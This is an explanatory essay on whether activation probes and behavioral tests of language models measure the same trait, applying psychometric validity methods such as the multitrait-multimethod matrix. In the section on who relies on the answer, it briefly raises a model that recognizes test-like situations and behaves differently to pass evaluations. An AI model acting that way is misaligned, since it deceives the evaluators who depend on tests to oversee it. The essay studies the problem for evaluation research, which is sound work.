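# Do activation-derived measures and behavioral tests of a language model measure the same trait?

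## The two kinds of measure and what agreement between them would mean

Researchers can score a property of a language model, such as its uncertainty or truthfulness, in two broad ways. A behavioral evaluation scores what the model writes or does, such as its answers, the confidence it states and the questions it declines. An activation-derived measure is calculated from the numbers inside the network while it processes the text. The two can conflict. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a small model asked to check 1,200 logical conclusions answered YES every time, but a simple classifier trained on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

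Which of those results describes the model's grasp of logic depends on whether both measure the same trait. That depends on how each number is produced.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and revises it layer by layer until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Most work on them looks at one place in the network, the residual stream, and follows the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of it. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A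 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes one layer's step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) mainly brings in information from other tokens, and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention's output is added. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

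Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can hope to find a property such as "this statement is false" partway through the network. A model with 30 layers that processes a 200-token question produces 6,000 vectors, one for each token at each layer, so anyone building an activation-derived measure has to choose which ones to use.

### Probes and difference-of-means directions

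A probe is a small classifier or regression that turns activations into a score. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers apply linear pattern classifiers to brain scans to work out what the brain represents at a given moment. Unlike brain scans, recordings of a language model's activations are exact.

Suppose the property is truth. The researcher collects statements with known labels, true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves the vector h at one layer and one token position, often the last token. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every entry of h, together with a constant b, so that

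s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Nothing in the language model changes during this training.

A probe's score means little unless it comes from statements the probe did not train on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on the final token, one layer at a time, using 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing. A random split like this can be too easy, because if many items share a template, the probe can do well on the test items by learning the template. To prevent this, Villuri and colleagues train on 29 logical structures, test on the thirtieth, and repeat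 until they have tested on each one. The layer should also be chosen without using the test data, since trying thirty layers and reporting the best test result partly fits the probe to the test. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer using validation questions from one trivia dataset and then keeps it for every test set.

Even when a probe succeeds on held-out data, some of that success may come from the probe rather than the activations. One check is a control task, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A large difference suggests that the activations carry the property, while a small one suggests that the probe is flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

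A difference-of-means direction needs no fitted classifier. The researcher averages the activations for examples that have the property, averages them for examples that lack it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

The score for a new text is h·v, which measures how far its activations lie along v. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), a study of models' ratings of their own moods, builds a sad-to-happy direction this way. The model answers 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. Martorell and Bianchi average the activations over each response, take the difference between the happy and sad responses, and rescale each entry by how much it varies within the two groups. They choose the layer where 40 separate texts, each written to express one mood or the other, show the largest gap between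 happy and sad. Because the direction is defined entirely by the example responses, v will also partly reflect length or informality if the happy responses happen to be longer or more informal.

### Three levels of access

Some measures fall between "inside" and "outside." Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The software running the model then uses those probabilities to pick a token. Measures computed from these probabilities are called output-distribution measures.

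| Level | What the researcher reads | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Vectors from inside the network | Probe scores; position along a difference-of-means direction |
| Output distribution | Probabilities of possible tokens | Answer likelihood; entropy; logit margin; P(True) |
| Behavior | The text or action itself | Correctness of answers; verbal confidence; abstention; agreement among repeated answers; judges' ratings |

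Answer likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, usually divided by the number of tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over many options. The logit margin is the gap between the logits of two candidate answers, such as YES and NO. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when shown a question with its own proposed answer. Verbal confidence is the figure the model writes when asked how sure it is.

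Log-probabilities are the easiest of these measures to misclassify. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls token probabilities the model's "internal" confidence, but they are outputs computed from the network's internal state. The logit margin is m = u·h_L, where h_L is the final vector (after the network's last normalization step) and u is the difference between the output weights of the two answer tokens. This has the same form as a probe, except that the model's own training set u, not the researcher. Components of h_L orthogonal to u do not affect m, and a middle layer may hold information that h_L lacks.

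The margin m is not behavior either. If the model may only write YES or NO and always takes the more probable word, it writes YES whenever m is above zero. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a 52% probability of YES and a margin of 4 to 98%, but the model writes YES in both cases. Villuri and colleagues state formally that each step from the final activations to the margin to the answer can lose information about the correct verdict but cannot add any. A finding that log-probabilities disagree with stated confidence therefore concerns the step from the margin to the answer, and leaves open what a probe of the activations would have shown.

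Surveys classify some measures differently. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort methods into black-box (text only), gray-box (some extra signals, such as token probabilities) and white-box (activations and weights). They list P(True) as black-box because the model is checking its own answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define the same measure as a token probability, which text alone does not supply. It seems sensible to classify a measure by the quantity that enters its score. P(True) would then belong to the output distribution if the score uses the probability of "True", and to behavior if it uses only the word the model wrote.

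The rule also matters for self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi ask a model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9, as a questionnaire would, but they compute the rating as an average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities, which makes it an output-distribution measure of a self-report. Semantic entropy is harder to classify. It groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. It is an output-distribution measure when the researcher weights the groups by token probabilities, and a behavioral measure when the researcher counts the answers in each group.

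### AUROC and calibration error

Researchers usually test such scores against an outcome, most often whether the model's answer was correct. Two statistics dominate, and they answer different questions.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the incorrect answer almost always has the higher score.

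Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the size of the numbers. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Take ten answers. The model gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are correct, a gap of 0.3. It gives the other five 0.6, and one is correct, a gap of 0.4. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35, which is poor. AUROC on the same ten answers is about 0.71. Now replace every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.2. ECE drops to zero and AUROC stays exactly where it was, because the order has not changed.

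A probe can beat verbal confidence on expected calibration error (ECE) only because it was trained to match its scores to the frequency of correct answers, even if both measures rank the questions identically. Comparisons between measures should therefore also separate ranking from scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* distinguishes association, where two scores rise and fall together across items, from magnitude agreement, where they are close on a common scale. Association is more basic to whether two scores reflect one trait. Researchers commonly report it as Spearman's correlation, which compares how the two scores rank the items and ignores their scale.

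### Convergent and discriminant validity

A probe and a behavioral test can each predict correct answers with an AUROC of 0.8 and still agree poorly with each other, since they may go wrong on different questions. Predicting the same outcome therefore does not show that they measure the same trait. Psychologists face this problem with personality questionnaires, and use the term construct validity for how well an instrument reflects what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to benchmarks, where the score on a set of mathematics problems is only an indicator of the mathematical ability people care about.

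Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same trait, such as a confidence probe and stated confidence. Discriminant validity requires a measure to agree less with measures of other traits than with other measures of its own trait. Papers that compare a probe with a self-report often provide only convergent evidence, which can mislead. For example, a confidence probe might correlate at 0.5 with stated confidence across a thousand questions about famous and obscure people. If the same probe correlates at 0.7 with a measure of how familiar the model is with each person, it looks more like a familiarity measure. The 0.5 correlation may arise only because stated confidence also rises for famous people.

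We expect confidence and familiarity to correlate somewhat, so discriminant validity does not require a correlation of zero between them. Testing it means comparing correlations across at least two traits and two methods, and the standard table for this is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Prediction, naming and use

Much confusion about probes comes from treating three different questions as one: whether a score predicts an outcome, whether it measures the trait it is named after, and whether the model uses the information the score captures.

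Prediction is the easiest kind of agreement to test, because it only requires computing an AUROC on held-out data. It is enough for some purposes, such as filtering out likely errors. An error filter works if the answers it flags are wrong more often than the others, regardless of what it detects.

A probe can be accurate without reading the property it is named after. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point and notes that the objection is an old one. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations in which the model answers honestly. In every training example, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the researcher cannot tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned. High accuracy on more examples of the same kind does not help. The researcher has to find or construct cases in which the two explanations predict different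 probe outputs, which here means cases in which the model says something false.

Use is a different matter again. Activations can contain information that later layers never draw on, such as leftovers from earlier processing. The usual phrase is that decodability is not use, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that a probe's weights cannot close the gap on their own: someone has to intervene. The commonest intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs,

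h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If pushing along a "confidence" direction makes the model state higher confidence, that is evidence that the direction influences what it states. The opposite intervention removes the direction from h and checks whether behavior changes. Both tests have known weaknesses, as Barez and colleagues point out. Steering may disturb other properties along with the intended one. A removal that changes nothing does not prove the information idle, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A failed probe is weak evidence too, since *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode.

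A probe and a behavioral test can disagree without either being faulty, because the probe may correctly read information that never reaches the model's output. In that case, the answer to "How truthful is this model?" would depend on whether the question is about what its activations contain or what it tells people.

### Who relies on the answer

Safety evaluators have a reason to want activation-derived measures. A model that recognizes test-like situations and acts differently in them can pass a behavioral evaluation, and its text may give no sign of this. But Barez and colleagues list judging safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes, so activation-derived measures need validation too. Behavioral measures are also useful in practice. Lin and colleagues describe agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) whose stated confidence at one step may serve as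 evidence for another agent. Outside users of closed models may have only text to go on. Researchers can check whether stated confidence tracks anything internal only on models whose activations they can read, and users of closed models have to hope that the result carries over.

Welfare assessments usually have no correct answers to check against. A model's stated confidence of 90% can be compared with how often it is right, but nobody has an independent record of how a model feels, or whether it feels anything. Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic's welfare assessments have asked models to rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale. Reading a 7 as a report of an inner state assumes that the number reflects something that existed before the question. It could instead reflect the question's wording or a general habit of giving pleasant ratings. Agreement with a probe is one of the few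 available checks, but the probe itself is built from examples that people labelled or prompted as happy and sad.

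## The multitrait-multimethod design and how to apply it to a model

Psychologists have to validate tests of anxiety or honesty without an independent record of how anxious or honest a person is. Someone checking a probe for a model's certainty is in much the same position. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test when there is no adequate outside standard. In one of its examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only meant to predict sweating. If a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as academic ambition, because ambitious students may also sweat over a failed exam. More correlations can separate the two explanations. Ambition becomes a poor one if the scores also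 correlate with other students' ratings of how tense the student is and with a separate anxiety scale, but have almost no relation to social class or career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one trait disagree, their correlation alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a fixed design for collecting the additional evidence needed. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates every correlation between the measures.

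The design starts from the fact that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty. Rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty as scored from a word-association test. Much of the 0.74 correlation probably reflects how children rate one another rather than a link between courtesy and honesty. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from the measuring procedure and not from the trait. It could easily arise with language models. Two probes may agree because the researcher trained them on the same prompts at the same layer, and two self-ratings may agree because the model gives high numbers whatever the question.

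### The blocks of the matrix and the four criteria

Two measures can share a trait, a method, both or neither, so the matrix holds four groups of correlations.

| What the two measures share | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Reliability | A certainty probe on two wordings of the same question |
| Trait only | Validity diagonal | A certainty probe and stated confidence |
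| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | A certainty probe and a familiarity probe |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A certainty probe and a quiz about the person in the question |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the table:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation of either measure with anything that shares neither its trait nor its method.
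3. It should also be higher than the correlation of either measure with other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. One of those three requires measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even this seemingly easy requirement. A harder criterion requires the same-trait correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and most of the data they gathered did not meet it.

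In Campbell and Fiske's best data set, 124 first-year clinical psychology students rated themselves on 22 traits, and their teammates and an assessment staff rated them on the same traits. Even there, none of the 22 traits passed every comparison with the competing cross-method correlations. Campbell and Fiske therefore used the criteria less to pass or fail measures than to decide which method to replace and which trait to define more sharply.

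A validity correlation is stronger evidence when the two methods are more different. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with the two at opposite ends of a continuum. Two probes at neighboring layers are close to the reliability end. A probe on the final layer and the logit margin are also fairly close to it, since both are weighted sums of nearly the same vector. Agreement between a probe and the confidence that the model writes down is better evidence because those methods differ more.

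Discriminant validity also can't be fully established. A researcher can use the matrix to show that a certainty probe differs from the truth and familiarity measures, but not that it differs from traits left out of the matrix, such as the difficulty of the question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. A single model judges 1,000 short statements about named people, such as a claim about where someone was born. The researcher measures three traits, each with a probe (P) and a behavioral test (B). The behavioral measure of certainty is the confidence the model states in its verdict. For truth, it is the share of ten sampled answers in which the model calls the statement true. For familiarity, it is the number of correct facts the model lists about the person. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and same-trait correlations are in bold.

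| | P-certainty | P-truth | P-familiarity | B-certainty | B-truth | B-familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-certainty | (0.90) | | | | | |
| P-truth | 0.40 | (0.88) | | | | |
| P-familiarity | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.85) | | | |
| B-certainty | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.75) | | |
| B-truth | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| B-familiarity | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

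Truth passes. Its two measures correlate at 0.60, and no other correlation involving either of them is above 0.40.

Certainty looks almost as good at 0.55, but the certainty probe correlates at 0.70 with the familiarity probe, so certainty fails the same-method comparison.

Familiarity fails both the cross-method and the same-method comparison. Its two measures correlate at only 0.25, which is reliably above zero with 1,000 statements. But the familiarity probe correlates more strongly, at 0.45, with stated confidence, which shares neither its trait nor its method. It also correlates more strongly with the other probes, at 0.70 for certainty and 0.35 for truth.

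The correlations among the traits also differ between the two methods. Certainty correlates more strongly with familiarity (0.70) than with truth (0.40) among the probes, but more strongly with truth (0.35) than with familiarity (0.20) among the behavioral tests.

If the probes agreed merely because they are all probes, the truth probe should correlate strongly with the other two, but it correlates with them at only 0.40 and 0.35. The 0.70 correlation between the certainty and familiarity probes therefore suggests that they share something the truth probe mostly lacks. The familiarity probe may largely measure certainty, which would also explain why it tracks stated confidence. The failure to converge may instead come from the fact-listing test, which correlates at no more than 0.25 with any other measure, as it might if it mainly measured how long a list the model tends to write. Campbell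 and Fiske suggest another possible explanation for any failure to converge, which is that the supposed trait is more than one trait. Recognizing a name and recalling facts about its owner could be separate abilities.

The researcher cannot tell from the matrix which of these explanations is right, but could learn more by counting how often each name appears in a large collection of web text. If the counts correlate with the familiarity probe but not with the fact lists, the problem is more likely to be in the fact lists. If they correlate with neither, the researcher may need to split "familiarity" into narrower traits.

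### Correlation and cause

Some psychologists reject the premise of this approach. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, validation should examine how the attribute affects the score, and correlations with other attributes are irrelevant.

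The objection applies even to truth, the trait that passed. Suppose that the truth probe and the model's verdicts both respond to how often people repeat a claim, and not to whether it is true. The two scores would then correlate, possibly more strongly than any other pair in the matrix. Adding a measure of how often people repeat each claim would expose this problem, but some other unmeasured cause could still affect both scores. The definition can also be more lenient than Campbell and Fiske's criteria. A very noisy probe might correlate poorly with everything and still be valid, as long as the model's certainty accounts for some of the variation in the probe's scores.

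A reasonable compromise is to use the matrix mainly to reject measures. It requires no intervention on the model, and the 0.70 correlation in the example is enough to show that the certainty probe isn't a pure measure of certainty. A pass is weaker evidence, because it doesn't establish that the trait causes both scores. To test that, the researcher has to change the model's certainty, for instance by supplying or withholding information, and see whether both scores change. Psychologists can rarely alter a trait so directly, or record every step between the trait and the answer.

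### Correcting for measurement error

Random error lowers correlations. Even if the certainty probe and stated confidence reflected exactly the same trait, reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 would hold their correlation to about 0.82, the square root of 0.90 × 0.75. The classical correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by that ceiling:

r_corrected = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. The corrected correlation for certainty is 0.55 / 0.82 = 0.67. The correction raises the correlation for truth from 0.60 to 0.72 and for familiarity from 0.25 to 0.32.

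The correlations that these three numbers are compared with need the same correction. The correlation between the certainty and familiarity probes rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and the one between the familiarity probe and stated confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.56. Certainty's corrected figure of 0.67 is still below 0.80, and familiarity's 0.32 is still below 0.56, so unreliable measurement does not explain either failure. The schoolchildren's honesty correlation also rises only from 0.12 to about 0.22, even though the word-association test had a reliability of just 0.38 for honesty.

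The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated. Campbell and Fiske warn that errors within one method tend to be correlated, which raises the same-method correlations. If an odd phrase in a question raises both probes' scores, part of the 0.70 correlation comes from shared error, and the corrected value of 0.80 overstates the correlation between their traits.

A researcher also has to decide what reliability means for a probe. A probe gives the same score (apart from tiny numerical differences) when the same text is run through the same network twice, so a simple retest puts its reliability at 1. Using that figure in the formula would put certainty at 0.64 instead of 0.67. But the retest misses the errors that matter, such as sensitivity to wording or to the particular training sample. It seems better to estimate reliability by scoring paraphrases of each question,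 or by training two probes on separate halves of the data and correlating their scores. The behavioral measure should be tested with the same changes of wording, because otherwise the correction will favor whichever method had the harder reliability test.

### Factor models and their problems

Reading a matrix by eye becomes difficult as it grows, so psychometricians have tried to divide each score into parts statistically. In the most complete version, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, the score for trait t measured by method m is

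x_tm = a_tm·T_t + b_tm·M_m + e_tm

T_t is an unobserved trait factor, such as certainty, that all measures of that trait share. M_m is a method factor that all scores from that method share, and e_tm is the remainder. If the scores and factors are standardized, and traits are unrelated to methods, then a² is the share of the variance in scores due to the trait and b² is the share due to the method. We would want to know these shares for the certainty probe. For example, if a probe had a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, 49% of the variance in its scores would come from the trait, 25% from the probe method and 26% from everything else.

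The worked example cannot supply them because its six measures yield only 15 correlations, while the model has 16 unknowns: six values of a, six of b, three correlations among traits and one between methods. Infinitely many splits between trait and method can fit the table perfectly, and there is no basis in the data for choosing among them. Statisticians say that such a model is not identified. Adding a third method, such as an output-distribution measure of each trait, helps because the resulting nine measures yield 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

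Even with enough correlations, the full model may not give a usable answer. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model often fails to reach a solution or estimates a negative variance, which is impossible. This has happened even with data that researchers simulated to suit the model.

Overlapping traits and overlapping methods can produce the same pattern of correlations. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61% of its systematic variance to a general factor, just over 21% to the form of the questions and just over 11% to their content. The correlations were consistent with the general factor being practical workshop experience, which would make it part of what the test was meant to measure, or with it being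 motivation or skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

Simpler models avoid some of these failures by assuming more. One sets the correlations between methods to zero. In the worked example, that leaves 15 unknowns for 15 correlations, so the model's fit can't be tested, and the assumption is doubtful if the researcher trained the probes on the language model's answers. Another replaces the method factors with correlations among the residuals. A third drops one method factor, which makes that method the standard for judging the others. This is awkward when the dispute is about which method to trust, because any consistent difference between the probes and behavior is then counted as method variance in whichever one isn't the standard.

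Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but with correlations corrected for measurement error. They use several indicators for every combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations among the underlying factors, and test statistically whether the same-trait correlations exceed those between different traits. They demonstrate the approach on an international survey of school students, with 18,047 cases and 25 combinations of trait and school subject. For a language model, the indicators could be several wordings of the confidence question for the behavioral test and several separately trained probes for the activation-derived measure.

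They also describe an index for the fourth criterion, which is the correlation between the two methods' lists of correlations among traits. In the worked example, the lists are 0.40, 0.70, 0.35 for the probes and 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 for the behaviors, and the index is about −0.15. Three pairs of traits are too few for that figure to be very reliable. The 22 traits of the clinical psychology students gave 231 pairs, and the patterns from self-ratings and teammate ratings correlated at 0.84.

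A large method factor can be worth studying in its own right. Campbell and Fiske observed that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure, and Marsh and colleagues treat both traits and methods as potentially meaningful. For example, a model's habit of stating 90% confidence regardless of the question interferes with measuring its certainty, but it is what someone would study to learn whether users can rely on what the model tells them.

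### Items, prompts, checkpoints and models

In psychology, each row of data is usually a person. With language models, the rows can be questions put to one model, different wordings of one question, checkpoints (versions saved during training) or separate models. The choice changes the matrix and what its correlations mean. If the rows are questions, a correlation between probe scores and stated confidence shows whether the two measures identify the same questions as uncertain. If the rows are models, it shows whether the models with the highest probe scores also state the highest confidence.

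The two can have opposite signs. Take three invented models, each answering three questions:

| Model | Probe scores | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 |
| C | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 |

Within each model, the two measures have a correlation of 1. Across models, the correlation between their averages is −1, because A has the lowest probe scores and the highest stated confidence, while C has the reverse. Pooling all nine rows gives −0.32, which describes neither relationship. A developer might have trained C to speak cautiously and A to speak boldly without changing how either ranks its questions. Researchers with data from several models should therefore calculate the correlations within each model first and report the comparison of averages separately.

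Probes make comparisons between models especially hard to interpret. The entries of an activation vector have no common meaning across networks, and the vectors may differ in length, so each model needs its own probe. A higher average score for one model could therefore come from the model or from the probe. Checkpoints from a single training run are easier to compare because a researcher may be able to apply one frozen probe to all of them, if the direction has not shifted during training. But neighboring checkpoints are nearly identical, so fifty of them provide much less information than fifty independent subjects.

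When the wording varies but the fact being tested stays the same, much of the variation in scores is unwanted. A high correlation between the two measures across wordings may then show only that the same phrases distort both.

The number of rows also affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. With 1,000 independent questions, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.64. With ten independent models, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, which includes both no correlation and a very strong one. Ten real models often provide less information than ten independent ones, because some share a base model, training data or a developer's habits. Questions can also depend on one another. If 1,000 questions come from 20 templates, the researcher should resample whole templates when estimating the uncertainty.

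Finally, the scores have to vary across rows. Campbell and Fiske caution that a narrow sample lowers reliabilities and correlations, and that the matrix is hardest to interpret when the narrowing affects some traits more than others. The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic problems is an extreme case, because a score that never changes can't correlate with anything. Easy trivia questions could similarly narrow the range of certainty scores but not of familiarity scores. Certainty would then look like the badly measured trait because of how the researcher chose the questions.

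### Circular agreement

The most serious problem specific to probes comes from their training labels. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a model's stated confidence, and the probe's scores correlate at 0.80 with stated confidence on new questions. Using new questions rules out simple memorization, but the two methods are still not independent, because the researcher trained the probe to imitate the behavior. The network also computes its words from its activations, so some function of the activations is bound to predict what it writes. The correlation shows that the probe found such a function, but it is little evidence that either score reflects certainty. Semantic entropy probes, which are trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, have the same problem when researchers compare them with those same sampled answers.

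Campbell and Fiske's own data may contain a milder version of this problem. The assessment staff saw the teammates' ratings before making their own, and staff and teammates agreed more than any other pairing. For talkativeness, their agreement was 0.82, against 0.47 between staff and self-ratings and 0.43 between teammates and self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske mention other possible reasons, including that both groups were rating someone else and that each score combined three people's ratings. They still gave most weight to the comparison between teammates and self-ratings, because neither group had seen the other's answers. Probe studies can likewise give most weight to comparisons in which neither measure was made using the other's results.

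*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) shows how a circular evaluation can hide a serious fault. St George's Medical School used an algorithm trained on past admissions decisions, and it screened out women and racial minorities. The algorithm could have looked accurate when tested against more of those decisions, because they would have had the same bias as the training data.

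Coston's remedy is a statistical test. The evaluator names an outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting, adjusts the predictions separately to fit each outcome, and checks whether the errors are larger for the unwanted outcome than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender. The result for race was inconclusive, because the test did not establish discriminant validity but may miss it where it exists. Applied to a certainty probe, the test could check whether the score predicts correct answers better than it predicts whether the question concerns a famous person. This needs only one measure of fame, so it is useful when the evaluator can't build a full matrix.

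Circularity comes in degrees, and labels from outside the model, such as a historian's verdict on whether a statement is true, carry less risk of it than labels taken from the model's answers. If the model agrees with the historian on 95% of the training statements, only the remaining 5% can be used to check whether the probe tracks the historian's verdicts or the model's answers, so researchers should report that overlap. They can also test a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers against a behavior that was not used in its training, such as whether the model declines a question when it has the option.

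A probe can still become a better measure than the labels it was trained on. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It later proved the better measure, because observers agreed on its readings and because it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A probe trained on stated confidence could improve on stated confidence in the same way. The evidence would have to be something other than agreement with stated confidence, such as the probe's success in predicting errors on questions where the model states the same confidence every time.

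### How well self-reports and tasks agree in people

People's self-reports agree poorly with their behavior, which is a reason not to expect close agreement between a model's self-reports and other measures of the same trait. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) collects results from meta-analyses and large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations between questionnaires and behavioral measures ranged from 0 to 0.20.

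Those figures are not a threshold that probes must meet, because they compare people with one another, while most comparisons of probes and self-reports are across questions within one model. The human results also depend on whether the comparison is between people or within one person. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted whether that person would snack in the next hour, but differences between people on the same task did not predict their snacking.

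The correlations are weak partly because a laboratory task usually records someone's best effort in an unusual, tightly controlled situation, while a questionnaire covers ordinary behavior across many situations. People with manipulative or callous personalities reported low empathy but did about as well as others on reliable tests of it, which suggests that they can empathize but tend not to. Results from a probe for what a model can recognize and a test of what it usually writes may differ for a similar reason.

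The other main reason is unreliability, and here a good experiment can make a bad measure. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, examined seven well-known laboratory tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a printed word. Almost everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, and in one large replication project every attempt reproduced the effect. To find out whether such tasks also rank people consistently, they had students take them twice, three weeks apart, and calculated

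reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions)

An experimenter wants everyone to show about the same effect, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect. But that uniformity also lowers reliability, the share of observed variance that comes from true differences between people. Suppose 40 people slow down by 80 milliseconds on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and nothing changes systematically between sessions. The average effect is about 28 times its standard error, which is overwhelming evidence that it exists, but the reliability is only 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. If a questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90 and a true correlation of 0.50 with this effect, the observed correlation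 would be only about 0.26.

Low reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues note that some reliable behavioral measures still correlate poorly with self-reports, and that correcting for attenuation does not always help. Behavioral tasks can also correlate poorly with one another. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* (2023) describes several studies that found low reliabilities or weak correlations among tasks, particularly tasks meant to measure the ability to hold back a response.

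Activation-derived measures are open to the same paradox. Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer for their sad-to-happy direction where the gap between sad and happy texts was largest. A large gap between those groups does not guarantee that the direction will rank neutral conversations consistently. Researchers therefore need to check its reliability on neutral conversations separately before interpreting a weak correlation with the model's own ratings.

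Better task design can raise reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports five experiments with modified tasks that pushed people to process the conflicting information, such as the meaning of the printed word in a Stroop task. Two of the modified tasks gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials each, compared with the 720 trials Hedge and colleagues had used for their Stroop task.

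## Truthfulness: probes and answers compared on the same items

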